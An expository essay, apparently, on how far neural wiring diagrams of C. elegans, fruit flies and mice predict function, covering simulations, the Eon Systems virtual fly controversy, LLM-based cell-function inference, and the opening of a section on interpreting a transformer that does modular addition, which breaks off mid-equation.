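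Eve Marder and others found that neuromodulators can move a neuron from one stomach circuit to the other. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes how a cell that contributes to the pyloric rhythm changes its firing tempo and joins the gastric mill circuit, while all its synapses stay in place. Other synapses have almost no effect until a neuromodulator strengthens them. A wiring diagram of the ganglion therefore shows which circuits are possible, but which of them is working at a given moment depends on the chemicals present.

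In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the neuron ADL detects a chemical released by other worms. ADL's ordinary synapses make the worm avoid the chemical, while its gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, encourage the worm to join the others. A neuropeptide receptor can shut down the cell at the other end of the gap junctions while leaving the avoidance route intact. Someone looking at the wiring diagram would see both routes but could not tell which way the worm would go.

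Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons across the worm's brain while it behaved. Their paper, *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, reports that some neurons also change which aspects of behaviour they encode when the animal's state changes.

These findings count against the idea that wiring alone is enough, but they do not refute the neural-first position, because neuromodulators are physical and researchers can measure them. The findings also show why researchers watched behaviour. A physiologist with electrodes in the ganglion could discover that a cell had switched from a fast rhythm to a slow one, but someone had to observe the stomach to learn that the slow rhythm grinds food.

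### The worm's wiring and its signals

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In the 1970s Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge began slicing worms thinly and photographing the slices with an electron microscope, and in 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* later filled a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, where researchers had previously assumed that a few neurons were typical of the rest. The revised map has 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions among the 279 connected neurons outside the throat.

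The map doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strong the connection is, and both matter for predicting activity. Modellers commonly assume that 26 neurons inhibit and the rest excite, because those 26 release a chemical that usually inhibits. This assumption is rough. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a neuropeptide. The number of synapses between two cells is also a poor guide to how much they matter. The sensory neurons that detect a touch on the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential for the worm's response, and it accounts for two of the synapses, along with two gap junctions.

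The last omission is signalling outside synapses. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped this additional network of neuropeptide signalling in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly. They genetically altered worms so that purple light would activate a neuron and every neuron would glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a brief pulse of light at one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. In 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs (6 per cent) showed a reliable response by a strict statistical test.

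The wiring helped somewhat in predicting which pairs these would be. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond than neurons several steps apart. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some neurons responded strongly when the wiring implied almost no response.

A signal can also reach a neuron indirectly, through other cells, so Randi and colleagues used a simulation to work out what the wiring predicted over all possible routes. They scored the predictions with

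R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based predictions scored below 0. When the researchers fitted the signs and strengths of the connections to their measurements, using only the connections on the map, the score improved but remained poor.

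Part of the discrepancy comes from signals outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can hardly release neuropeptides in the usual way, and the wiring predicted these worms' signals better, though still not well. The neuron RID has only a few weak connections, yet activating it in ordinary worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring-based simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides, often within a second. Many biologists had associated neuropeptides with slower signals.

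The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Randi and colleagues describe. A wrong assumption in the simulation would look like a failure of the wiring map. The altered worms crawled at about a seventh of the usual speed or less, so their signals may also have been abnormal. But the RID result doesn't depend on the simulation, and it is the best evidence that the map omits something important.

*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* draws a more favourable conclusion about the wiring from the same recordings. Its model also allows only the connections on the map, but the modellers fitted their signs and strengths to data from the stimulation experiments. In worms left out of the fitting, the model predicted responses 92 per cent as well as the responses could be reproduced. Because responses varied a good deal between worms and between trials, this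 does not mean the predictions were 92 per cent accurate. When the modellers shuffled the connections, keeping the same number, the predictions became much worse. The worm's actual wiring therefore contains a lot of information about its signals, which researchers can use once they have measured the signals too.

Adding connections that were not on the map didn't improve this model, which is surprising if signals outside synapses are important. Perhaps too few pairs of neurons depend on these signals to affect the score much, or perhaps the model reproduces their effects by passing a signal through several synapses. In the second case, the model could correctly predict that a neuron will respond but be wrong about how the signal got there. Mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides help test this, because a signal that travels through ordinary synapses should persist in them, and most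 of RID's signals did not.

### The 2012 debate

On 2 April 2012, before either study, the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and Anthony Movshon debated the value of connectomes at Columbia University. Seung had written a popular book arguing that people's wiring makes them who they are. According to Hutton's *Brain Brawl*, he told the audience that a full map might let researchers see memories in the connections and find wiring faults that cause disorders such as schizophrenia. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), by a blogger who watched online, describes Seung as more cautious that evening than in his book.

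Movshon replied that researchers had had the worm's connectome for a quarter of a century and still had no comprehensive model of how its nervous system produced its behaviour. He granted that people had used it to design elegant experiments, "but that connectome by itself has not explained anything". He also doubted that anyone could infer the computations neurons perform from the connections between them, and pointed out that molecules inside the synapses, which the connectome doesn't show, may be essential for keeping memories.

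Worm researchers objected. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie had used the map, together with earlier findings, to predict which neurons make a worm back away when touched on the head and move forward when touched on the tail. He confirmed the predictions by destroying those neurons with a laser. Shawn Xu used the map to help find four neurons that respond to light, an ability nobody had expected in an animal that lives in dark soil. Cornelia Bargmann told Scientific American that her laboratory consults the diagram for every experiment, but she did not want a huge project to map larger brains because researchers were "not quite good enough at reading them".

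Movshon was right that the connectome "by itself" was not enough to explain the worm's behavior. Chalfie knew what he wanted to explain because he had seen worms recoil from touch, and he had to kill cells with a laser to test his reading of the connectome. But his work had already contradicted Movshon's other claim, that the connectome had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the worm.

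Later findings support the narrow version of his verdict. *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025) compared the wiring diagram with the signals that Randi and colleagues had measured. It looked for a "rich club" in each network, meaning a group of highly connected neurons that also connect heavily to one another. Only one pair of neurons belonged to both clubs, so a researcher who used the wiring diagram to identify the worm's most influential neurons would mostly have chosen the wrong ones. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) found that the effective connections between the worm's neurons change with context, and concluded that the anatomy is insufficient on its own.

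Other recent work suggests the map is more useful than he allowed. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) takes its connections from the map and other quantities from recordings, and its simulated neurons switch between forward and backward crawling in much the same irregular way as the worm's. The journal version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, compares the model's responses with the measured signals. The modellers used earlier experiments on crawling to choose which neurons to put at the model's centre, so the model supports combining the map with other evidence.

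Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, stimulated neurons in a simulation built from the worm's wiring and grouped the cells that responded together. The neurons for crawling forwards and those for crawling backwards fell largely into separate groups, while those for smell, taste and touch were spread over several. Gap junctions influenced the grouping most. The wiring does correspond to behaviour here, but Sar and colleagues recognised this because earlier researchers had worked out which neurons serve which behaviour. Forty years after White's map, they still describe the relation between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

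Movshon went further in a written statement for a second debate in 2016, reproduced in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2016 Debate* (2016). He argued that knowing the form of a circuit is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding its function. The evidence from the worm supports him on sufficiency but is mixed on necessity. Randi and colleagues predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better from measured signals than from wiring, but the shuffling test shows that the right connections help a great deal in predicting the signals themselves.

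### Whether complete data would be enough

Neural-first researchers can accept every failure described so far and deny that it counts against them, because nobody has yet had complete data on any nervous system. White's map did not show which connections were excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong they were. Randi and colleagues recorded responses to stimulating one neuron at a time, in worms that could not move. Degeneracy makes it hard to infer a circuit's settings from its output, but researchers can avoid that problem by measuring the settings directly. Predictions have improved when researchers have added some of the missing measurements.

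Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, make this case for the worm. Their co-author Konrad Kording had earlier tested neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor. They argue that earlier attempts to simulate the worm failed because nobody had run experiments designed to supply the data a simulation needs: "Data was the limiting factor all along." Citing the lobster simulations, they argue that watching a worm and recording its ongoing activity will never be enough. Researchers also have to stimulate neurons in many combinations and learn how each one's output depends on its inputs.

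Haspel and colleagues propose giving worms a gene for light sensitivity that switches on at random in about one neuron in 150. A worm has 302 neurons, so on average two would respond to light, and a flash would activate both without being aimed. The combination would vary from worm to worm. They estimate that they would need 900,000 seconds of recording, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. (They give this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours.) One automated microscope could handle about 50,000 worms a year. They would then train a model of each neuron on the results and connect the models to a simulated body in a simulated environment. In a trial on an artificial network of 100 neurons, stimulating the cells improved predictions far more than recording for longer did.

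This is a convincing plan for predicting what worms do. If it worked, it would show that a simulation can produce an animal's behaviour without any psychological theory, at least for behaviour that takes minutes; Haspel and colleagues leave learning out for now. It would not show that neural data alone are enough to work out what the neurons are for. The simulation must reproduce a list of behaviours, including crawling, feeding, laying eggs and mating, that biologists compiled by watching worms. Haspel and colleagues also regard prediction as only a first step towards interpreting the simulated activity in terms such as decision-making, memory and attention. The microprocessor's simulation was already complete, and the methods tried on it still did not reveal its design.

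To separate the two readings, researchers would have to hide the animal's behaviour from some of the people analysing its neurons. They could choose a little-studied species of worm. One team would film it and keep the films secret, while another collected all the data that Haspel and colleagues want, including which neurons drive which muscles. One group of analysts would receive only the neural data and write down what the animal can do, which cells are responsible, and what it could no longer do if particular cells died. A second group would do the same using both the neural data and the films. If incomplete data have been the only obstacle, the first group should come to match the second as the measurements improve. If function can't be found without behaviour, the first group should still do worse, even when its simulation predicts every muscle contraction.

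The analysts would also have to work without biologists' knowledge of *C. elegans*, because it would help them in the same way that a library of known components helps engineers analyze unfamiliar chips. Another worm, *Pristionchus pacificus*, shows how much this could matter. It preys on other worms, while *C. elegans* eats bacteria. Max Planck Institute for Biology's *The mind of a predatory worm* (2025) reports a comparison of their connectomes that found that the difference in feeding accompanies changes throughout the wiring, not just in a few synapses. Analysts who had both maps but had never seen either animal eat would find many differences but have no obvious reason to connect them with hunting.

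The result might well be mixed. Analysts who know how the muscles attach to the body could probably work out that certain neurons make the worm crawl backwards. They would also need to know what was touching the worm to discover that it crawls backwards to escape, or that a movement of the mouth is a bite. Haspel and colleagues include the surroundings in their simulation because so much of behaviour depends on them, but a description of how an animal acts on its surroundings is already a description of its behaviour.

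## Predicting function from the wiring of fly and mouse brains

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, more than 400 times as many as *C. elegans* has in its whole body. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a connectome of the fly brain with roughly 50 million synaptic connections. It has many of the same gaps as the worm's connectome. It doesn't show neuropeptides, and Eve Marder points out in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that it also leaves out electrical synapses, so anyone tracing a signal through it will miss parallel routes.

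Modellers have filled the gaps with assumptions and compared their simulations with living flies. Flies suit this work because geneticists have bred lines in which light switches a single type of neuron on or off. Laboratories can therefore test a simulation's predictions one cell type at a time.

### Turning the map into a simulation

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons. They began with the number of synapses from each neuron to every other, and assumed that twice as many synapses have twice the effect. The map doesn't show directly whether a synapse excites or inhibits, but a machine-learning program can predict which chemical a neuron releases from how its synapses look under an electron microscope. Each neuron got a plus sign if its predicted chemical excites other cells and a minus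 sign if it inhibits them. The strength of a connection is then

strength = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The modellers could adjust only the last number, the effect of a single synapse. They took the others from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons.

One equation describes every neuron:

rate of change of voltage = (input − (voltage − resting voltage)) ÷ 20 milliseconds

When a neuron fires, the input to each neuron it contacts jumps by the strength of the connection and then fades, losing about 63 per cent every 5 milliseconds. The input raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, while the rest of the equation pulls it back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets to −52. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron because it adds up its inputs while gradually losing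 them.

Suppose one spike reaches a resting neuron through 100 excitatory synapses. With these settings, the neuron's voltage rises by at most about 4.3 millivolts, but it must rise by 7 for the neuron to fire. Two such spikes arriving together would raise it by about 8.7, so the neuron would fire.

Real fly neurons vary much more than the simulated ones. The simulation leaves out their shapes, gap junctions and neuropeptides, as well as whether the fly is hungry. Every simulated neuron also stays silent until the modellers stimulate some of them.

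### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, and in every simulation this triggered MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

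Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar and eight made MN9 fire. The simulation was less accurate about which neurons a fly needs to extend its proboscis. Experiments had identified five, but only three of them reduced MN9's firing by more than a fifth when silenced in the simulation.

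For a larger test, the researchers took 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region, switched each one on with light in living flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types it had predicted would not lift it also did. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent.

But only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent. The ten correct positive predictions are much better evidence, because a type picked at random would have had only about a 13 per cent chance of lifting the proboscis.

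Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could test were correct. Because "no" was so often the right answer for the 106 types, they also give the rate without them, which is 84 per cent. In *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, publicity for a later project, Eon Systems co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". He probably took this figure from the test of the 106 types, the part of the study where a high score means least.

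Some of the predictions were surprising. One group of taste neurons, identified by the receptor Ir94e, responds to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9, but they could not stop it from firing in response to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could. Shiu and colleagues then activated each group in living flies. Both reduced feeding responses to weak sugar water, but only the bitter-sensing neurons abolished the response to strong sugar water, as predicted.

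The grooming results show why a simulation can be more useful than reading the map by eye. Flies clean their antennae when something disturbs the touch-sensitive neurons at the base. Two groups of these neurons connect to a cell called aBN1, which helps to trigger grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation only the first group activated aBN1 strongly, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect that both would. Recordings from living flies showed the same result. The likely reason is that the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that act on aBN1. Silencing those three in the simulation let the second group activate aBN1, though nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

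The simulation failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and in a simulation where every neuron starts out silent, there is nothing for it to inhibit. The simulation also missed the role of Usnea, which flies need to respond to sugar. The researchers suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides. When they reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. In the worm, too, neuropeptides carried signals that the wiring didn't predict.

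This is good evidence that wiring can predict which cells take part in a simple behaviour. It isn't a discovery of function from neural data alone, because Shiu and colleagues knew what the cells at both ends of the circuit did. Other biologists had worked out which neurons detect sugar and which muscle MN9 moves. Without that knowledge, the simulation would have shown only that activity in one group of cells makes a distant cell fire, with nothing to connect this to eating.

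### Training the wiring on a task

Instead of giving every neuron the same settings, researchers can have a computer search for them. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that processes vision. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They fixed the connections and their signs from the data and left 734 numbers for the computer to find: how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types.

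The researchers then showed the model video clips and trained it to identify which way each part of the picture was moving. The computer adjusted the 734 numbers at each step of training to reduce the error. A second, smaller network converted the simulated neurons' activity into the answer. It received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion itself. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model from different starting points, without using any recordings from real flies.

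Afterwards they compared the activity in the models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Physiologists had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the typical prediction across the models was right for all of them. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two families of cells known for responding to movement in one direction and not others. But some predictions were wrong, such as the response to brief flashes that the group of models best at the task predicted for a cell called Tm4.

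To find out where this success came from, the researchers kept the wiring and gave the neurons random settings. These untrained models still predicted well which cells prefer brightening and which prefer dimming, but did badly on direction of movement. Models that were trained on the task but given only a rough outline of which cell types connect to which also did badly. The wiring and the signs of the connections were therefore enough to predict whether cells prefer brightening or dimming, but predicting direction required both detailed wiring and training.

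Even the two together left some ambiguity. In real flies, a cell called T4c responds to upward movement. The 50 trained models fell into three groups: in one T4c preferred upward movement, in another it preferred downward movement, and in the third it had no preference. The correct group was best at the task, but the average errors were close, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. A single measurement from a real T4c is enough to rule out the other two groups. It also settles the behaviour of two other cells whose preferences were reversed in the downward models.

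Choosing a training task means assuming something about what the circuit does. The researchers chose motion detection because decades of experiments had shown that these circuits detect motion, and they note that the visual system does many other things. If they had trained the same wiring to recognise food by its colour, training would have favoured settings that helped with colour, and the predictions for T4 might well have been wrong. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that the settings may need fitting again if the task changes. They call the method a workaround for missing measurements.

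Researchers could try to infer the task from the wiring by training a model with that wiring on many tasks and seeing which it learns best. Models that detected motion better also had more realistic T4 and T5 cells (the correlation was 0.60), which gives the idea a little support. But people would still have to choose the list of tasks based on what they know about flies.

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, who include Shiu, would rather measure the missing settings. They want to image each synapse's shape and molecules, record how the same synapses respond to stimulation, and train a program to predict the responses from the images. The program could then supply settings for circuits that nobody has recorded from. They suggest starting with the retina, and accept that failure there would mean the method doesn't work. If it does work, researchers could run a simulation without assuming a task,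 though they would still have to work out what the simulated circuit was doing.

Researchers disagree about how precise predictions from the existing map can be. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from many cell types in the fly's visual system and found that types with similar connections did not necessarily respond to similar things. Clandinin told The Transmitter that simulations based on the map are like a pointillist painting, which shows a scene from a distance but dissolves up close, and that some papers "have tried to stare at every dot."

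### A virtual fly and its critics

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating, beside an image of a flickering brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Clark (2026), in *The First whole-brain emulation*, quotes Wissner-Gross, who called it "a copy of a biological brain" and denied that it was a trained program imitating biology.

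Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It explains that the team, which included Shiu, connected his simulation to another group's virtual body, which has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program works out what the body is touching or tasting and activates the matching sensory neurons in the simulated brain. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands out of the brain, converts this into instructions such as "walk faster" or "turn left", and moves the body accordingly. The new position changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

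Separate controllers, not the simulated brain, work out how to move the six legs. Their builders had trained them to imitate the walking of real flies. In a living fly, much of this work happens in the nerve cord, which the simulation leaves out. The team used only a few of the fly's more than a thousand command neurons, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. They also connected Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but describe its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Learning, hunger and other internal states are mostly missing.

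Eon Systems compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how little the simulated brain has to do. A short program with three rules (clean the antennae if there is dust, eat if food is underfoot, otherwise walk towards the food) could operate the same controls and produce much the same video. The company warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can produce all of an animal's behaviour.

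Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the simulated fly's body hides its brain's errors. If the simulated brain sends a badly timed signal, the walking controller smooths it into an ordinary step. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so viewers can't tell whether the brain is choosing. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, thinks a real emulation must reproduce the brain's internal activity as well as the fly's behaviour. One of its tests would be whether the simulated fly has the same internal compass as a living one.

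Shiu responded to the criticism in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He agreed that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. The article also quotes Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model and thought that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body this way.

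### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a preprint that came close to testing Turaga's suspicion. *The digital sphinx* describes a simulated fly body controlled by a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs. The body sends sensory signals to the worm's neurons, and an artificial neural network converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Brunton's team got the simulated fly to walk by training the artificial network with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many movements and a reward strengthens those that work.

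A worm's brain presumably contains no instructions for walking on six legs, so the trained converter must have supplied most of the skill, using the worm's neurons as a source of varied signals. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even a network of 300 neurons has enough randomness for a training program to turn its activity into reasonable leg movements.

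The experiment greatly weakens lifelike movement as evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a body with trained controllers walks convincingly even when its simulated brain is inaccurate, its walking is almost no evidence that the brain is accurate. This problem affects prediction as well as explanation, because a simulation can behave correctly in the situations its builders trained it for but incorrectly everywhere else.

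The fly's wiring may still matter to how it walks, and Shiu and colleagues' earlier results may still hold. They did not train their simulation to extend a proboscis, and it almost always failed to do so when they shuffled the strengths of its connections. Cowley recommends the same kind of check for virtual animals, swapping in a randomly connected brain to see whether the behaviour persists.

Modellers can also compare how quickly different networks learn. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a network based on the whole fly connectome to control a simulated fly's body, and trained the network by reinforcement learning. It learned several kinds of movement with less practice than the other networks they tried. Because those networks had the same body and the same kind of training, this is better evidence that the wiring matters than walking alone would be. But a network can learn quickly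 for reasons unrelated to how flies walk, such as each neuron connecting to relatively few others, and fast learning doesn't show that the trained neurons do the same jobs as the real ones.

### Working out what unfamiliar cells do

A more demanding use of a connectome is to predict the function of cells when nobody yet knows it. Sebastian Seung, who had defended connectomes against Anthony Movshon in 2012, tried this in the fly's visual system. His 2024 paper, *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, proposed that three Dm3 cell types and three TmY cell types help the fly see shapes.

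A fly's eye is a grid of hexagons, and the brain behind it has a column of cells for each one. When researchers sorted Dm3 cells by their connections, they found three types rather than two, and the fibres of each type ran along a different axis of the grid. Anatomists had previously thought the fibres were scattered at random. A cell that collects signals from a row of neighbouring columns should respond most to a line or edge lying along that row, so the three types together could signal which way an edge is tilted.

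*Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports that Seung used the wiring diagram to predict that certain cells help flies distinguish shapes, and that recordings from living flies later confirmed this. Nobody had first observed flies distinguishing shapes and then searched for the cells responsible, which makes this the clearest counterexample to the claim that researchers must study behaviour before they can interpret a circuit.

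But Seung also relied on knowledge from outside the wiring diagram. He knew that the cells were part of the visual system and that each column corresponded to a direction in space. He also knew from research on mammals that a cell can respond to tilted edges. If he hadn't known the cells were visual, he might have noticed three sets of parallel fibres without having any reason to think of shapes.

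Kyllmann and Keesey describe two more cases. In the first, one type of TuTuA cell receives signals from LC10a cells and inhibits LC10c cells, and a second type does the reverse. This looks like a switch between two streams of information about fly-sized objects. The TuTuA cells also receive connections from neurons involved in aggression, which suggested that a fly's mood might control the switch, and experiments on aggressive behaviour supported this. In the second case, a newly discovered cell, LT52, seems placed to stop a fly from steering towards its own leg while it grooms. Recordings show that the cell responds to the fly's own movements, but researchers have not yet silenced it to see whether the fly turns.

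In all three cases, people interpreted the wiring using what they knew about neighbouring cells. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, automated this. Their program searched thousands of papers and collected short descriptions of what 411 types of fly neuron do. For each of the roughly 9,000 types in the brain, it then gave a language model a list of that type's direct and indirect connections and any known functions of the connected cells. The model had to infer what the cell does, and the program withheld the answer if biologists already knew it.

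To score the inferences, Yin and Cardona used another program that converts text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content. They compared each inference with the published description for 488 cell types of known function, including types that experts had catalogued by hand. The inferences were closer to the description of the right cell than to those of other cells, by a modest but consistent margin.

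Language models are trained on scientific papers, so the model might have memorised the answers. Yin and Cardona ran two controls to test this. In the first, they kept the name of the cell being tested but removed the functional descriptions and gave the other cells meaningless names. This lowered the score for 77 per cent of cell types. The model did well on T4a, a well-known motion detector, probably because its training data included papers about that cell. For CB0499, a less studied cell that helps extend the proboscis, it produced a vague account of a "left-preferring decision gate" that mentioned no particular sense or movement.

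In the second control, they replaced every name, including that of the cell being described, but kept the functional descriptions. This time only 41 per cent of types scored lower than with the full information, and overall scores were nearly as good.

The comparison shows that the model relied much more on functional descriptions than on recognising names. It also suggests that wiring without functional information is of little use to this model, because it did badly even when it was given the names. A cleaner test of wiring alone would have removed both the names and the functional descriptions.

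Neither control shows how much the wiring contributed once the functions were included. If most of a cell's neighbours respond to smells, a guess that the cell is involved in smell will often be right, however the cells are connected. Yin and Cardona could test this by keeping the descriptions and shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did with their simulation. Their scoring is also crude, and they acknowledge they have not systematically checked whether similar scores mean that two descriptions agree about function. The vague answer about CB0499 scored 0.40 and the good one about T4a scored 0.55.

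The best single result is the model's inference that a visual cell called LoVPN responds to objects only when signals from other senses are weak, and that a cell called LHPV6m1 is one source of the inhibition. In June 2026, another group reported that LoVPN responds more strongly to light when a fly has lost its antennae, and that silencing LHPV6m1 improves visual learning. The language model was released before then, so it can't have used the report. But this was the only suitable new paper that Yin and Cardona found, so it is one success among about 9,000 inferences.

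The method can only describe cells in terms that biologists have already used for other cells. Yin and Cardona also applied it to six larger circuits, some for steering and some for memory. In the first example they give for each, the circuit helps a fly approach or look for food. All six circuits may do this, or the model's output may reflect how often laboratories study hungry flies and the smell of vinegar. For these larger circuits, the program also feeds its earlier inferences back to the model, so an early mistake can spread.

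This resembles how engineers identify the parts of an unfamiliar chip by using a library of known components. The fly's library covers those 488 types, whose functions biologists learned by stimulating, silencing and recording from cells and watching what flies did. The method therefore supports the integrating position, since it makes functional knowledge about a few cells useful for thousands of others.

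### Wiring and activity in the same mouse

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly's. In 1979 Francis Crick said it was "no use asking for" the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to providing this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

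Researchers put a mouse on a treadmill and showed it artificial patterns and clips from films, sports videos and computer-generated scenes. Over several days, they used a microscope to record the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the main visual area of the cortex and three neighbouring areas. Then they killed the mouse, cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes for six months. From the images, computers reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. People have corrected the computers' mistakes for only some of the neurons, and the map is still improving.

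Because the researchers matched the recorded neurons to the reconstructed ones, they could test whether neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other. Earlier, smaller studies had found that they do, and the new data show that this tendency holds across layers of the cortex and between visual areas. Finding this required both the recordings, which show what each neuron responds to, and the reconstructed wiring, which shows which neurons it contacts.

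The finding shows how the cortex connects its cells, but not what the connections are for. Linking neurons with similar preferences might, for example, help a mouse see a faint edge or fill in the hidden part of an object. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would have to interfere with the connections and test what the mouse could still see. This mouse watched videos without performing a task, so the data include its running and eye movements but no decisions about what it saw.

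The data also come from only one animal, and many of the neurons receive signals from parts of the brain outside the cubic millimetre. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues list the dataset among efforts to align structure with activity, but say that most such data lack molecular details of the synapses, measurements of electrical currents or enough experiments that disturb the cells.

Comparing wiring with activity required another model. It is hard to judge from recordings alone how similar two neurons' responses are, because a mouse can watch only a limited number of videos and neurons respond a little differently each time. The researchers therefore trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the video, and used it to compare what the neurons respond to.

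## Artificial neural networks in which every connection is visible

Researchers can completely examine an artificial neural network, such as the one that helped to compare the mouse's neurons. The network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by its connection's weight, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network gives the right answers.

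Researchers can read every weight and every unit's activity in an artificial neural network, change any of them, and run the same input again as often as they like. Neural-first researchers therefore can't blame failures here on missing data, as they can with worms and flies. The microprocessor offered the same access, but engineers had designed it and could say what each part was for. The people who build a neural network choose its size and its task but not what the individual units will do, so there is no designer's diagram to check an explanation against.

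### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small single-layer transformer does arithmetic. Transformers are the kind of network behind language models. They trained this one on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so that 100 + 50 gives 37.

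The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it rather suddenly became almost perfect on pairs outside the training set.

The trained network places the numbers around a circle. In the simplest version, 100 sits 100/113 of the way round and 50 sits 50/113 of the way round. Adding the two angles gives one full turn plus 37/113 of another. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the sum lands on 37 without a separate step to subtract 113. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as representing numbers by rotations and combining them.

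The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. If *w* is the angle between one number and the next, two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

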